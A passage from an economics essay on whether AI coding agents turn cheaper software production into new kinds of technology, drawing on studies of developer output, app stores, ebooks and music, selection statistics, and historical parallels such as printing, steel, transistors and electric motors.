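Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between incoming work and human effort at that stage, and θ is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when incoming work rises by 1%.

Autocomplete is the best case for estimating θ and σ because it helps only with the first stage, writing lines of code. Any later gain must have passed through every stage in between. The economists found that θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 best reproduce the autocomplete row of the table. These values make ρ equal to −3.

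The formula's predictions can be checked against the measured increases. With 228% more lines, A is 3.28, and A^(−3) is about 0.028. Then 0.75 × 0.028 + 0.25 = 0.271, and raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.54, or 54% more files (51% measured). Using 1.54 as the new A gives 30% more commits (36% measured). Repeating the step gives 19% more pull requests (11% measured), 13% more projects (14% measured) and 9% more releases (10% measured).

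The low value of σ comes from how the gain shrank across stages. When two inputs substitute poorly, most of a gain disappears at the first stage where it meets a fixed supply of the other input, and much less is lost at later stages. The decline roughly followed this pattern, with the gain falling from 228% to 51% in a single step.

With an infinite number of lines of code, the formula gives 9.5% more releases, compared with 9.1% for the 228% increase in lines that autocomplete achieved. If the model is right, autocomplete had already delivered nearly all the extra releases in 2022 that faster code-writing could ever produce.

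But interactive agents raised releases by 20%, about twice that limit. Within the model, this can happen only if they also help at later stages. The rest of their row in the table is consistent with this, since files, commits and pull requests all rose by much more than the formula predicts for a tool that only writes lines. Autonomous agents raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%, presumably because they open pull requests themselves. The limit applies to help with writing code, and each generation of tools has also helped with other steps.

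The elasticity of 0.25 measures how well code can replace human effort within software production. It is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the economy as a whole, but theirs measures how well software can replace everything else. The 0.25 estimate is rough. A model with two parameters will usually fit five data points fairly well, and this one assumes that both parameters are the same at every stage. It also holds human effort fixed, although a programmer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing. Demirer and colleagues call the production function "highly stylized" and treat the result as suggestive.

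### What one company did about review

In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports Demirer's view that the bottlenecks in the later stages come from ways of working designed before AI. Demirer suggests that firms use smaller teams and move people from writing code to merging, releasing and maintaining it.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized firm that sells software to other businesses told its engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The firm paid for AI tools and put no limit on their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the firm's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

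The firm reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI accounts for only part of that increase. He and colleagues' preferred estimate, which compares each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues in the same months, is a 46% increase. Two stricter methods give increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate an effect that grows as people use the tools more.

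Developers do not seem to have split the same work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of pull requests that added features grew faster than the total.

Human review did not keep up with the firm's output. The total number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of human reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Something similar may be happening in open-source projects, where *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review.

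The optimistic interpretation is that review was a weak link and the company removed it. In support of this, quality did not visibly suffer. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes after merging them, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The pessimistic interpretation is that the company lowered its standards and the harm has not yet appeared. The share of changes undone is a crude measure of quality because it misses code that works today but will be hard to alter next year. The data cover only about 14 months after the first agents, which is too short a period to show which interpretation is right.

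The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, to about $19, which is still small compared with an engineer's salary. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a figure too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Because the company was unusually keen on AI and generous in providing it, He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

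### More apps, but no more use

A merged pull request doesn't show whether anybody wanted the change, so Demirer and colleagues looked at four places where people get software: Apple's App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store (for browser extensions), and SourceForge (an older site for desktop programs).

Between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps appeared on the App Store each month from 2023 to early 2025, and the number rose to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. On Google Play, the number fell from more than 120,000 a month in mid-2020 to about 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000, but the increase began in 2024, before AI agents wrote code. There was no acceleration on SourceForge.

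To measure use, the economists added up the installations that each month's new apps received in their first three months on Google Play and Chrome. For the App Store, where installation figures are not public, they counted ratings instead. They had no comparable measure for SourceForge. The totals stayed roughly level on the App Store and Google Play and continued to fall on Chrome. They would have risen if the additional apps had found additional users.

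A growing share of new apps attracted almost no users. On the App Store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. On Chrome, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. Google Play had a smaller increase in apps with fewer than 100 downloads.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the new apps did little for consumers, whether as hits or as niche products that suit a few people better than anything before. There is good evidence against a wave of new hits, because hits would have raised the totals. The claim about niche products is stronger than the data support. If the share of new App Store apps that reach ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, a 50% rise in new apps is enough to keep the number reaching that mark constant. The App Store's increase was larger than that by spring 2026, so the number of new apps with a modest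 audience may well have held steady or grown.

The flat totals have two possible explanations, and the data are not enough to distinguish them. The additional apps may not be very good. AI has made it easy to publish a program, but a developer must still test, polish and adjust it until people want it, and those steps may be as slow as ever. Or the apps may be as good as earlier ones, but people cannot find them or have no time for them. Search rankings and word of mouth can bring only so many new apps to anyone's attention. This second explanation is Smith's argument about attention, as DeLong summarises it.

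A third possibility is that it is too early to tell. The store data end in May 2026, and three months is a short time for an unknown app to find users, or for its developer to learn from them and improve it. Ratings and downloads are also poor measures of value, since an app that ten people depend on at work may be worth more than a game that thousands install and soon stop playing.

### Software that nobody sells

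Software like the tyre shop's stock program doesn't compete for anyone's attention, never reaches an app store, and rarely appears in a public repository. Demirer and colleagues list the absence of enterprise and internal software among the main limits of their study.

In *The Customer Is the Builder* (October 2026), Malo, Yu and Qiu looked for signs that organisations are building such software themselves instead of buying it. American national accounts show the opposite, if anything. Software that firms write for their own use fell from 14.0% of private software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while ready-made software rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. However, government statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so the figure would not change if the same staff used agents to build twice as much.

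Surveys give a different impression. The consulting firm McKinsey gathered 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026. Malo and colleagues report that 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because coding agents let it make its own version. Nobody checked whether the homemade versions worked or how much money was involved. In a separate survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 13,338 people who build software inside their organisations described what it was for. About 77% wrote small scripts, 63% wrote tools for their own team, and only 18.6% said they were replacing a paid product.

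The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between 32% and 18.6% means little. The more useful finding is that much of this software is small and local. A script that saves a team an hour a week adds to output, but no app store or investment series would record it. The public data may therefore understate the benefits of cheap programming, though this gives little reason to think they conceal a new kind of technology.

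### Counting software and judging it

None of these measures could identify a new kind of technology if one appeared. The first spreadsheet and the thousandth to-do list would each count as one release. Figures for early use would be slightly more informative, but only if the technology became popular within three months.

One part of the test for a qualitative advance is whether further inventions can build on it, and programmers publish many packages of code for others to use in their own programs. Malo and colleagues found that the number of new packages began to grow much faster after February 2025. On the main registry for Python, annual growth had slowed from 26% before the release of ChatGPT to 1% after it, then recovered to 23%. On the registry for Rust, another programming language, growth fell from 39% to 19%, then rose to 123%. The trend turns at different dates on different registries,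 and spam may account for some of the increase. The figures also count only the packages published and don't measure how many inventions depend on them.

Daniotti et al. measured novelty differently, by looking at which packages developers used together. A program that combines a mapping package with one for analysing language may do something neither could do alone, and earlier researchers have treated new combinations as a sign of innovation. At the American level of AI use in late 2024, developers tried 2.7% more new combinations. That is slightly less than the 3.6% rise in contributions, so it may mean only that people who write more code try more things. A combination can also be new to a programmer without being useful to anyone else. The data also predate agents, so the 2.7% figure is not an estimate of what agents can do.

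The most striking burst of programming in this research came in autumn 2026, and the programs it produced can be examined directly. Malo and colleagues describe the Craft suite, 12 open-source applications that had only 12 days of public history when they examined it. In that time the suite grew to 2.6 million lines of code, and at least 61% of its commits credited an AI system as co-author. More than 800 outside developers offered changes. According to the suite's own roadmaps, the typical application is about half ready for real work. All 12 imitate products that people could already buy, including Photoshop, Word, Excel and AutoCAD.

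## Do more attempts produce better inventions?

Coding agents have so far produced many more programs, most of which hardly anyone uses. That would matter little if a few of them were excellent. Nobody can predict which attempt will succeed, so the way to get a very good program may be to make many attempts. This is the main reply to the abundance objection, and its strength depends first on some arithmetic.

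### The best of many attempts

If the quality of each attempt is a random draw from a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes people's heights fairly well, the best of 1,000 attempts is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000,000 is about 4.9 above it. If men's heights have a standard deviation of 7 cm, the tallest of 1,000 men is on average about 23 cm above the mean and the tallest of 1,000,000 about 34 cm, so having a thousand times as many men adds only about 11 cm to the height of the tallest.

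Incomes and city sizes vary far more than heights, and economists often describe them with a Pareto distribution. When its exponent is 2, values above any given level are four times as common as values above twice that level. If the values of attempts follow this distribution, the best value grows with the square root of the number of attempts, so a thousand times as many attempts make the best value about 32 times as large.

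The table below shows the expected best attempt for the normal, exponential and Pareto distributions. The exponential produces extreme values more often than the normal and less often than the Pareto.

| Attempts | Normal (standard deviations above average) | Exponential (multiples of the average) | Pareto, exponent 2 (multiples of the average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 28 |
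| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 886 |

In all three columns, the best of n attempts is roughly the level that a single attempt has a 1-in-n chance of passing. In the Pareto case, the chance of passing a level x is proportional to 1/x², so the best grows with √n. In the normal case, each equal increase in x reduces the chance by a larger factor than the last, so each further gain takes a larger multiple of attempts.

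The distribution affects how large each improvement is, but not how many there are. The thousandth attempt always has a 1-in-1,000 chance of beating every earlier one. Counting the first attempt as an improvement, 1,000 attempts produce about 7 improvements on average, and 1,000,000 produce about 14.

It is hard to say which column describes software. App use is extremely uneven. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports that about a fifth of new apps on Google Play reached 10,000 installations within a year, and about one in twenty reached 100,000. Reaching ten times as many installations was therefore only about four times as rare, whereas a Pareto exponent of 2 would make it a hundred times as rare. But popular apps attract users partly because they are already popular, so the quality of apps may vary much less than their installations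 do.

### Choosing the winner

More attempts help only if someone can find the best one. Let ρ be the correlation between how good a candidate looks when someone chooses it and how good it turns out to be. (It has nothing to do with the ρ in Demirer and colleagues' formula.) If both qualities are normally distributed and we measure them in standard deviations from the average, then

expected true quality of the chosen candidate = ρ × expected apparent quality of the best-looking one

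Among 1,000 candidates, the best-looking one appears to be 3.24 standard deviations above average. If ρ, the correlation between apparent and true quality, is 0.5, its true quality is on average only 1.62 standard deviations above. If ρ is 0.6, it is 1.94 above. Reaching 1.94 with ρ still at 0.5 would take nearly 12,000 candidates, so this modest improvement in selection helps as much as making about twelve times as many attempts. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.75 helps as much as making a thousand times as many.

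The formula is too pessimistic for some Pareto-like cases. If a few candidates are far better than the rest and the errors in judging candidates are of ordinary size, even a crude test is enough to identify the best ones.

There are also two occasions for judgement, and they affect the argument in opposite ways. If people could predict success accurately before building anything, they would already have built the best ideas, and cheaper programming would add only the weaker ones. Bad predictions beforehand make extra attempts more valuable. Bad judgement afterwards makes them less valuable, because the good ones go unnoticed. Waldfogel (2013), in *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products*, accordingly suggests that a larger number of releases helps consumers "if they can sift through the offerings", and gives internet radio and online reviewers as new ways of doing so. Automated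 tests can do the same job for software when the goal is clear, such as making a calculation run faster. They are much less help in deciding whether a new kind of program is worth having. (Drug companies faced a similar problem when they began testing compounds in bulk, as a later section describes.)

### Search and recombination in growth theory

Economists have built theories of long-run growth on the same statistics. In Samuel Kortum's 1997 model, each new idea is a random draw, and technology improves when a draw beats the best so far. For steady growth, the best idea has to improve by a constant percentage every time the number of draws doubles, as it does with a Pareto distribution. With a normal or exponential distribution, each doubling brings a smaller percentage gain than the last, and growth fades unless the number of draws rises at an ever faster rate.

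This assumption is awkward because Xavier Gabaix showed that exponential growth itself produces Pareto distributions, so it is unclear which explains the other. Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, calls this a "chicken and egg" problem and tries to get around it using Paul Romer and Martin Weitzman's idea from the 1990s that inventions are combinations of existing things.

Suppose a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients. There are then 2^N recipes, so 10 ingredients make about 1,000 recipes and 20 make about a million. In the exponential column of the table, this increase raises the best recipe from 7.5 times the average to 14.4 times, so doubling the ingredients roughly doubles the quality of the best recipe. If the number of ingredients grows by a constant percentage each year, so does the quality of the best recipe, even without a Pareto distribution. The published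 version, Jones (2023), proves more generally that combinatorial growth in the number of draws can produce exponential growth from ordinary thin-tailed distributions.

Someone still has to test the recipes. Jones (2022), in slides on the same paper, repeats the observation that a child's chemistry set allows more combinations than there are atoms in the universe, which requires only about 270 ingredients. No laboratory could test more than a tiny fraction of them. Weitzman concluded in his 1998 paper, *Recombinant Growth*, that growth is ultimately limited by people's capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones, since the supply of potential ideas is practically endless.

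For software, it therefore matters whether agents are trying more recipes or adding ingredients. In the exponential case, running a thousand times as many trials with the same ingredients raises the best result from 7.5 to 14.4. Each new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes for everyone. It also comes close to meeting the second part of the test for a qualitative advance, because other inventions can build on it. Most of the new apps are recipes. The recent increase in published code packages might include new ingredients, but only if the packages do something that existing ones do not.

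Songyuan Teng, an economist at Yale, uses software as an example of recombination because programmers build new applications from reusable libraries. Teng also raises the possibility that recombination crowds out fundamentally new ideas. This could easily happen in programming, where assembling existing parts is usually the quickest way to satisfy a customer.

### Songs

The economist Joel Waldfogel and several co-authors have studied how quality changes when the number of new products rises or falls sharply. Recorded music provides the clearest case for more attempts. The number of new music products tripled between 2000 and 2008 as recording, promotion and distribution became cheaper.

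Aguiar and Waldfogel (2016), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, estimated what the additional songs were worth to American listeners. They built a model of demand from digital sales in 17 countries and used it to simulate removing two thirds of the songs released in 2011 from the American market. Removing the songs that sold worst reduced consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, by about $0.5 million. Removing the songs with the worst prospects, judged by such things as the artist's past sales, genre and record label, reduced it by about $10 million. The second loss is 20 times as large because some of the unpromising songs became hits.

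The factor of 20 depends heavily on how well record companies can predict success. The economists' forecast explained 32% of the variation in how well songs did, a ρ of about 0.57. When they simulated a forecast that explained 43%, a ρ of about 0.66, the factor fell to 7.6. Record companies may well predict better than the forecasting model did, because they can listen to a song before releasing it and the model could not. But songs from independent labels, many of which the major companies had passed over, took a growing share of the bestseller lists.

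Even the larger gain, $10 million, was only about 0.14% of the roughly $7 billion Americans spent on recorded music in 2011. Listeners already had some two million older songs, so losing 90,000 new ones made little difference to most listeners. There is also reason to doubt that output will rise in step with falling costs. In Aguiar and Waldfogel's model, the cost of releasing the marginal song had to fall almost a hundredfold, from about $1,800 to $19, to triple the number of releases.

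### Apps that nobody made

Janßen and colleagues studied a fall in the number of attempts by tracking 4.1 million apps on Google Play from 2016 to 2019. The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), came into force in May 2018. It raised the cost of developing apps and limited what developers could earn from users' data. The number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47.2%.

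The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 43.7%, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40.0%. Use of each quarter's new apps, relative to the number of Android users, fell by 45.3%. If developers could predict success, they would have dropped the apps that were going to fail anyway, and the number of hits would have stayed about the same. Janßen and colleagues conclude that success was close to completely unpredictable, although the smaller fall in big hits suggests that developers had some idea of what would work.

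The study has no control group, since the law affected developers and users worldwide. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) criticises this, says a key variable is missing, and argues that the study probably overestimates how many existing apps the law drove out. New releases on Apple's App Store also fell by about half, and on both stores the fall began before the law took effect. Developers may have been preparing for the law, or the boom in apps may have been ending. The second explanation would weaken the lesson about attempts, because if people had already found the apps they wanted, developers would release fewer apps and each new group of apps would attract less use, without either decline causing the other.

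The figures also have to fit what has happened since 2025, when the number of new apps rose sharply but their total early use did not. A plausible explanation is that programming used to take enough effort to filter out weaker ideas. A developer who gave up in 2018 had been prepared to spend weeks or months on an idea, whereas someone using an agent may have spent an afternoon. The extra attempts may therefore be worse on average than the old ones, in which case they can't be treated as more draws from the same distribution.

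### Books after language models

Book publishing is a direct test of this. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that the number of new ebooks on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in early 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. They randomly sampled about 331,000 titles and used the number of reader ratings as their main measure of quality. They also ran extracts from about 48,000 of them through an AI detector. The share containing AI-written text was close to zero until the end of 2022 and passed 60% during 2025.

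Books containing AI text attracted about 61% fewer ratings than human-written books in the same category and month, after adjusting for how long each had been on sale, so average quality fell. But so many more books were released that the number of moderately successful ones rose. In categories where releases grew faster, books ranked below the top 200 for their month were more successful than books at the same rank had been before. There was no detectable gain within the top 200.

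A lower average can produce this pattern by itself. Reimers and Waldfogel illustrate it with 200,000 draws from a normal distribution before AI and 1,000,000 afterwards, with the average half a standard deviation lower. The 10,000th-best book improves from 1.6 standard deviations above the old average to 1.8, but the best falls from about 4.5 to 4.4. The later books are better only from about 700th place down. Readers gain from having more decent books, but the reply to the abundance objection requires the best attempt to improve, and here it does not. If quality instead followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, five times as many attempts would more than double the best, so quality would have to fall by more than half to cancel the gain.

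*AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, by Reimers and Waldfogel, estimates that AI-assisted books raised the consumer surplus from each year's new releases by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. Other assumptions about how readily readers swap one book for another give between 3% and 10% for 2025. The paper's January version, which had a different title, suggested an eventual gain of a quarter to a half. That projection was for a fully adjusted market, so it does not directly contradict the 7.2% estimate, but the current abstract says that AI books raised surplus "only modestly".

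These estimates cover only the first three years, and the gap between AI and human-written books has been closing. Most of the gap also reflects which authors use AI, since it shrank to between 35% and 40% of its original size when Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author. If more successful authors adopt the tools, or the tools keep improving, the average could recover and the top ranks could begin to improve.

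There is some evidence on why more attempts might not produce better inventions. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) gave professional illustrators AI assistance. The early stages went faster, but further effort improved the picture less, and a significant number accepted a worse final result to save time. Coding agents could affect programmers in the same way if a quick version is nearly as good as one that takes weeks. But in an online market for images, Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that the arrival of AI producers raised the quality and variety of the images people made and bought, while displacing those made without AI.

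### Is a better song a new kind of thing?

Waldfogel's studies measure how many people bought, installed or rated a product. A song that sells a million copies still does what earlier songs did, and the same is true of most popular apps. Even if the top products scored far higher on these measures, they would be better products of a familiar kind and would fail the first part of the test for a qualitative advance.

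More attempts could still help produce new kinds of technology, because any one of them might be the first of its kind. Suppose that one program in 100,000 is. A thousand programs would then have about a 1% chance of including one, and a million would almost certainly include several. The spreadsheet began as one program among many. Success is hard to predict, which is a good reason to let people try ideas that look unpromising.

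This argument assumes that the extra programs are as likely to do something new as the old ones. A copy of an existing product has almost no chance of that, however good it is, and all 12 applications in the Craft suite were copies. People may use agents to try strange ideas that were never worth a programmer's salary, or they may use them to make familiar things for less. We cannot predict which they will do with software from the sales figures for songs and books.

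### A million attempts by the same model

The arithmetic so far also assumes that the attempts are independent. Programs written by different people fail for many different reasons, but a few AI models now write a large share of new code. If a model tends to choose the same design, a thousand programs built with it may share the same flaw.

If quality is normally distributed and any two attempts have a correlation of r, the expected quality of the best attempt, measured from the average, is √(1 − r) times what it would be if the attempts were independent. At r = 0.5, the expected best of a million attempts falls from 4.9 standard deviations above average to 3.4, about the same as for 2,000 independent attempts. At r = 0.9, it falls to 1.5, about the same as for ten independent attempts.

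Nobody appears to have measured r for programs written by agents, so these values are only illustrations. Evidence from writing suggests that the problem is real. In a 2024 experiment that Reimers and Waldfogel cite, Doshi and Hauser found that help from AI made individual stories more creative but also more similar to one another. Selection can also suffer, because a model that misses a flaw when it writes a program may miss it again when it reviews the program. This would lower ρ as well as raise r.

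A model's attempts can be less correlated when different people give the instructions. A tyre dealer and an astronomer will ask the same model for very different programs, and their requests draw on knowledge that the model may not have. Ten thousand people with different problems are therefore likely to get more from a million attempts than one company that asks a model for a million app ideas.

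## When did cheap production lead to new kinds of technology?

Songs, ebooks and most apps are finished products, and cheaper ways of making them have mostly brought more songs, ebooks and apps. Optimists about software can point instead to printed books, steel, transistors and DNA sequencing. All became far cheaper, people used far more of them, and inventions followed that no quantity of the older technology could have provided. The low price explains more of this in some cases than in others.

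### Printed books

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable metal type in Mainz by about 1450. Over the next 50 years the price of books fell by two thirds, according to Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011). Dittmar and Skipper Seabold report in the LSE Business Review that prices went on falling, by 2.4% a year for more than a century, or 1.7% after allowing for changes in content and format. Over 100 years, those rates compound to falls of 91% and 82%.

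The cost of making a copy fell much further. In 1483 the Ripoli press in Florence charged three florins for 1,025 copies of a translation of Plato, while a scribe would have charged one florin for a single copy. Our World in Data calculates this as a 341-fold fall. Book prices fell far less, partly because buyers also had to pay for paper and transport. A reconstructed budget for Gutenberg's Bible in Kohl's *The World of Early Printing and Vassar College* allots almost as much to paper and vellum as to wages. In the late 1500s, moving books 360 km across France added 20% to their price.

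*Charting the “Rise of the West”* (Buringh and Van Zanden, 2009) estimates that Western Europe produced some 3 million books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts it produced in the fourteenth century. It attributes the growth after 1450 to lower prices and higher literacy. Using these figures, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* calculates that output doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it. Both rates are rough, because the figures for printed books multiply the editions in library catalogues by an assumed print run, and those for manuscripts depend on many corrections.

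At first, presses mostly printed the same kinds of books as before. Kohl cites an estimate that 44.5% of fifteenth-century printed books were religious and 8.5% were science or pseudo-science. Some printers flooded their markets, much as app developers have done since 2025. One Augsburg firm printed 36,000 books when the city had about half that many people.

That last figure comes from *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought* (Eisenstein, 1968). The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the best-known case that print changed science. A medieval scholar often had to travel from library to library, and might spend a career commenting on one text. With cheap books he could put several on the same desk, notice where they disagreed and combine them. In growth theory's terms, print gave each scholar more ingredients. It also gave readers in different cities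 the same tables and diagrams, so they could correct an error once and keep the correction. In her 1979 book, as quoted on the website A Working Library, she calls this fixity "a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning".

Eisenstein's example is astronomy. As a student in the 1480s, Copernicus probably struggled to see even one copy of Ptolemy's *Almagest*, the standard ancient work, but by the end of his life he had three editions. Tycho Brahe could buy Ptolemy's complete works at 14. (The passage appears in *Book review*, a review of the shorter version of her book.) If she is right, print meets both parts of the test for a qualitative advance. A thousand scribes could have made a thousand copies of an astronomical table, but each copy would have had its own mistakes.

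Many historians think she is wrong. Stallybrass, a literary scholar, writes that most people in the field believe Adrian Johns discredited her thesis by showing that printed books were no more fixed or reliable than manuscripts. In a review of a book by the librarian David McKitterick, Johns (2006) agrees with McKitterick that people achieved standard texts gradually, through shared habits and rules, and that the press was only one cause. Stallybrass still believes in a printing revolution, but he thinks it came from blank forms rather than books. One printer made 142,950 indulgences, certificates of forgiveness with a space for the buyer's name, for one monastery in 1499 and 1500. Governments soon copied the format to collect taxes.

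China is another difficulty for Eisenstein's argument. A reviewer of her book pointed out in The New York Review of Books in 1979 that the Chinese printed on a large scale from the tenth century without developing modern science. The reviewer suggested that this was because carving wooden blocks was slow and expensive, and movable type saved little work in a script with thousands of characters. If so, cheap printing depended partly on having an alphabet. Gutenberg also needed paper, an ink sticky enough for metal, and the steel punches that coin makers used. Dittmar and Seabold find that competition mattered too, with one more printer in a city cutting local prices by 25%.

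The economic effects of printing came slowly. Cities that had a press by 1500 had grown no faster than others in the fifteenth century, but grew 60% faster than similar cities in the sixteenth. Dittmar checked whether printers had picked promising cities by using distance from Mainz, which predicts where presses went but not how fast cities were growing beforehand. Ports gained most, probably because merchants learned arithmetic and bookkeeping from printed manuals. Dittmar thinks print did less to spread industrial techniques, which travelled with skilled workers. Economists have found no effect of printing on productivity or income per person across whole economies.

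The subject of the books seems to have mattered more than their number. *Knowledge and Growth* (Queiró, 2018) matched 5.5 million books published between 1450 and 1800 to the later growth of the cities that produced them. Books on technology and finance had the strongest association with growth. Books on religion and literature, which made up most of the total, had no reliable association. Only 12% of the records give a subject, so these results are less certain than the size of the sample suggests. The number of technology books did not rise sharply until the eighteenth century, more than 250 years after Gutenberg.

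### Steel

Until the 1850s steel was used for springs, blades and tools. Railways and builders used iron because steel was slow to make in quantity. Makers baked bars of wrought iron in charcoal for days and often remelted them in small pots. In 1856 the English inventor Henry Bessemer announced that he could make steel by blowing air through molten pig iron. The oxygen burned off the carbon and silicon, which kept the metal hot without extra fuel. The process could convert several tons in about 20 minutes.

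American steel rails cost about $166 a ton in 1867 and less than $18 in 1898. Even after adjusting for a general fall in prices, the drop was about three quarters or more. American steel output rose from roughly 20,000 tons in 1867 to more than 10 million in 1900.

Rails came first because railways were already buying iron ones and wearing them out. At one busy spot in Derby station, the Midland Railway had to replace iron rails every few months. A steel rail laid there in 1857 was still in good condition six years later. Steel rails saved a lot of money and allowed heavier trains, but they improved an existing technology rather than creating a new kind.

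Tall buildings with metal frames are a better example of something new, because more bricks would not have led to them. Brick walls that carry a building's weight have to be thicker the taller the building is. The 16-storey Monadnock Building in Chicago, finished in 1891, has walls about six feet thick at the base, which take up space the owners could have rented out. In a framed building, a metal skeleton carries the floors and the walls just keep out the weather. Chicago's Home Insurance Building of 1885 had a frame of iron and some steel, and frames made entirely of steel followed within about five years.

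Steel wasn't enough for tall office buildings either. Tenants wouldn't rent a tenth-floor office without a safe lift, which Elisha Otis had demonstrated in the 1850s. Bare steel weakens in a fire, so builders had to learn to encase it. They also had to brace frames against the wind and support them on Chicago's soft ground.

Steel also needed further inventions. Bessemer's first customers got brittle metal, and Robert Mushet cured one cause by adding iron rich in manganese. Sidney Gilchrist Thomas and Percy Gilchrist solved the problem of phosphorus in the ore in the late 1870s by changing the lining of the converter. Engineers came to prefer steel from the open-hearth furnace for bridges and frames, because the process was slower but easier to control. British rules banned steel bridges until 1877. Large machines required more than cheap steel. Charles Parsons's steam turbine of 1884 needed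 very accurate machining, and the tools that could cut steel at high speed used special alloys that Frederick Taylor and Maunsel White developed around 1900.

Engineers could build very tall metal structures without steel if someone would pay for them. The Eiffel Tower, completed in 1889 and about 300 metres tall, is made of wrought iron. Cheap steel helped make tall metal frames common in ordinary commercial buildings.

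### Transistors

A transistor amplifies or switches an electric current. Valves, which look like small light bulbs, did the same job before Bell Labs made the first transistor in 1947. For about ten years afterwards, manufacturers mostly used transistors to make smaller versions of familiar devices, such as hearing aids and radios.

In 1958 Fairchild Semiconductor sold its first transistors to IBM for $150 each. Apple's iPhone 15 Pro, which went on sale in 2023 at $999, has 19 billion transistors in its main chip. Even if the whole price had paid for those transistors, each would have cost about five millionths of a cent, making them almost three billion times cheaper than Fairchild's, before allowing for inflation. The number of transistors per person has risen on a similar scale, as in Jones's comparison of desktop computers.

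No number of valves could replace that chip. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, had about 18,000 valves, and one failed every couple of days. It used about 150 kilowatts. A machine with 19 billion such valves would need about 160 gigawatts, a third of the average electricity consumption of the United States. Several valves would fail every second, so the machine could hardly finish a calculation.

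Price was only part of the change. The same advances in manufacturing that made transistors cheaper also made them smaller, more reliable and less power-hungry. Even if valves had been almost free, 19 billion of them would not have fit in a pocket-sized device.

Personal computers also needed the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one piece of silicon, and the microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processor on one chip. The Altair, a computer kit that sold well to hobbyists, appeared in 1975, 28 years after the first transistor. Smartphones came about 30 years later and depended on lithium-ion batteries, touchscreens and mobile networks. Personal computers and smartphones both needed software, which was still expensive to write.

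Graphics chips are the clearest case of a cheap component that turned out to have a use its buyers had not foreseen. A video game must calculate the colours of millions of pixels many times a second. Each pixel's calculation is fairly simple and depends little on the others, so Nvidia and its competitors designed chips that do hundreds of calculations at once. Training a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, consists mostly of multiplications and additions that these chips can also do at the same time.

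In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained a network called AlexNet on two gaming cards in about six days. In a contest to identify what photographs showed, its five best guesses were all wrong for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the nearest competitor. Gamers had in effect paid to develop the hardware. But the researchers also needed a training method from the 1980s, 1.2 million photographs that people had labelled by hand, and CUDA, which Nvidia had released in 2007 to let programmers use its chips for calculations other than graphics.

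### Solow's remark and the electric motor

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." By then, personal computers had been on sale for more than ten years, and the transistor was 40 years old. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, then slowed about ten years later. Dittmar compares economists' failure to find the effects of computers in the figures from before the mid-1990s with their failure to find the effects of the printing press.

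The economic historian Paul David gave an influential explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric power stations opened in New York and London in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly another 20 years to reach half.

The reason was factory layout. A steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine, so owners built on several floors and put the machines wherever the shaft could reach them. Many of the first owners to buy an electric motor used it to turn the same shaft, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this meant replacing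 their existing factories, and few owners would do that until the old ones wore out. David attributed about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to the spread of electric motors.

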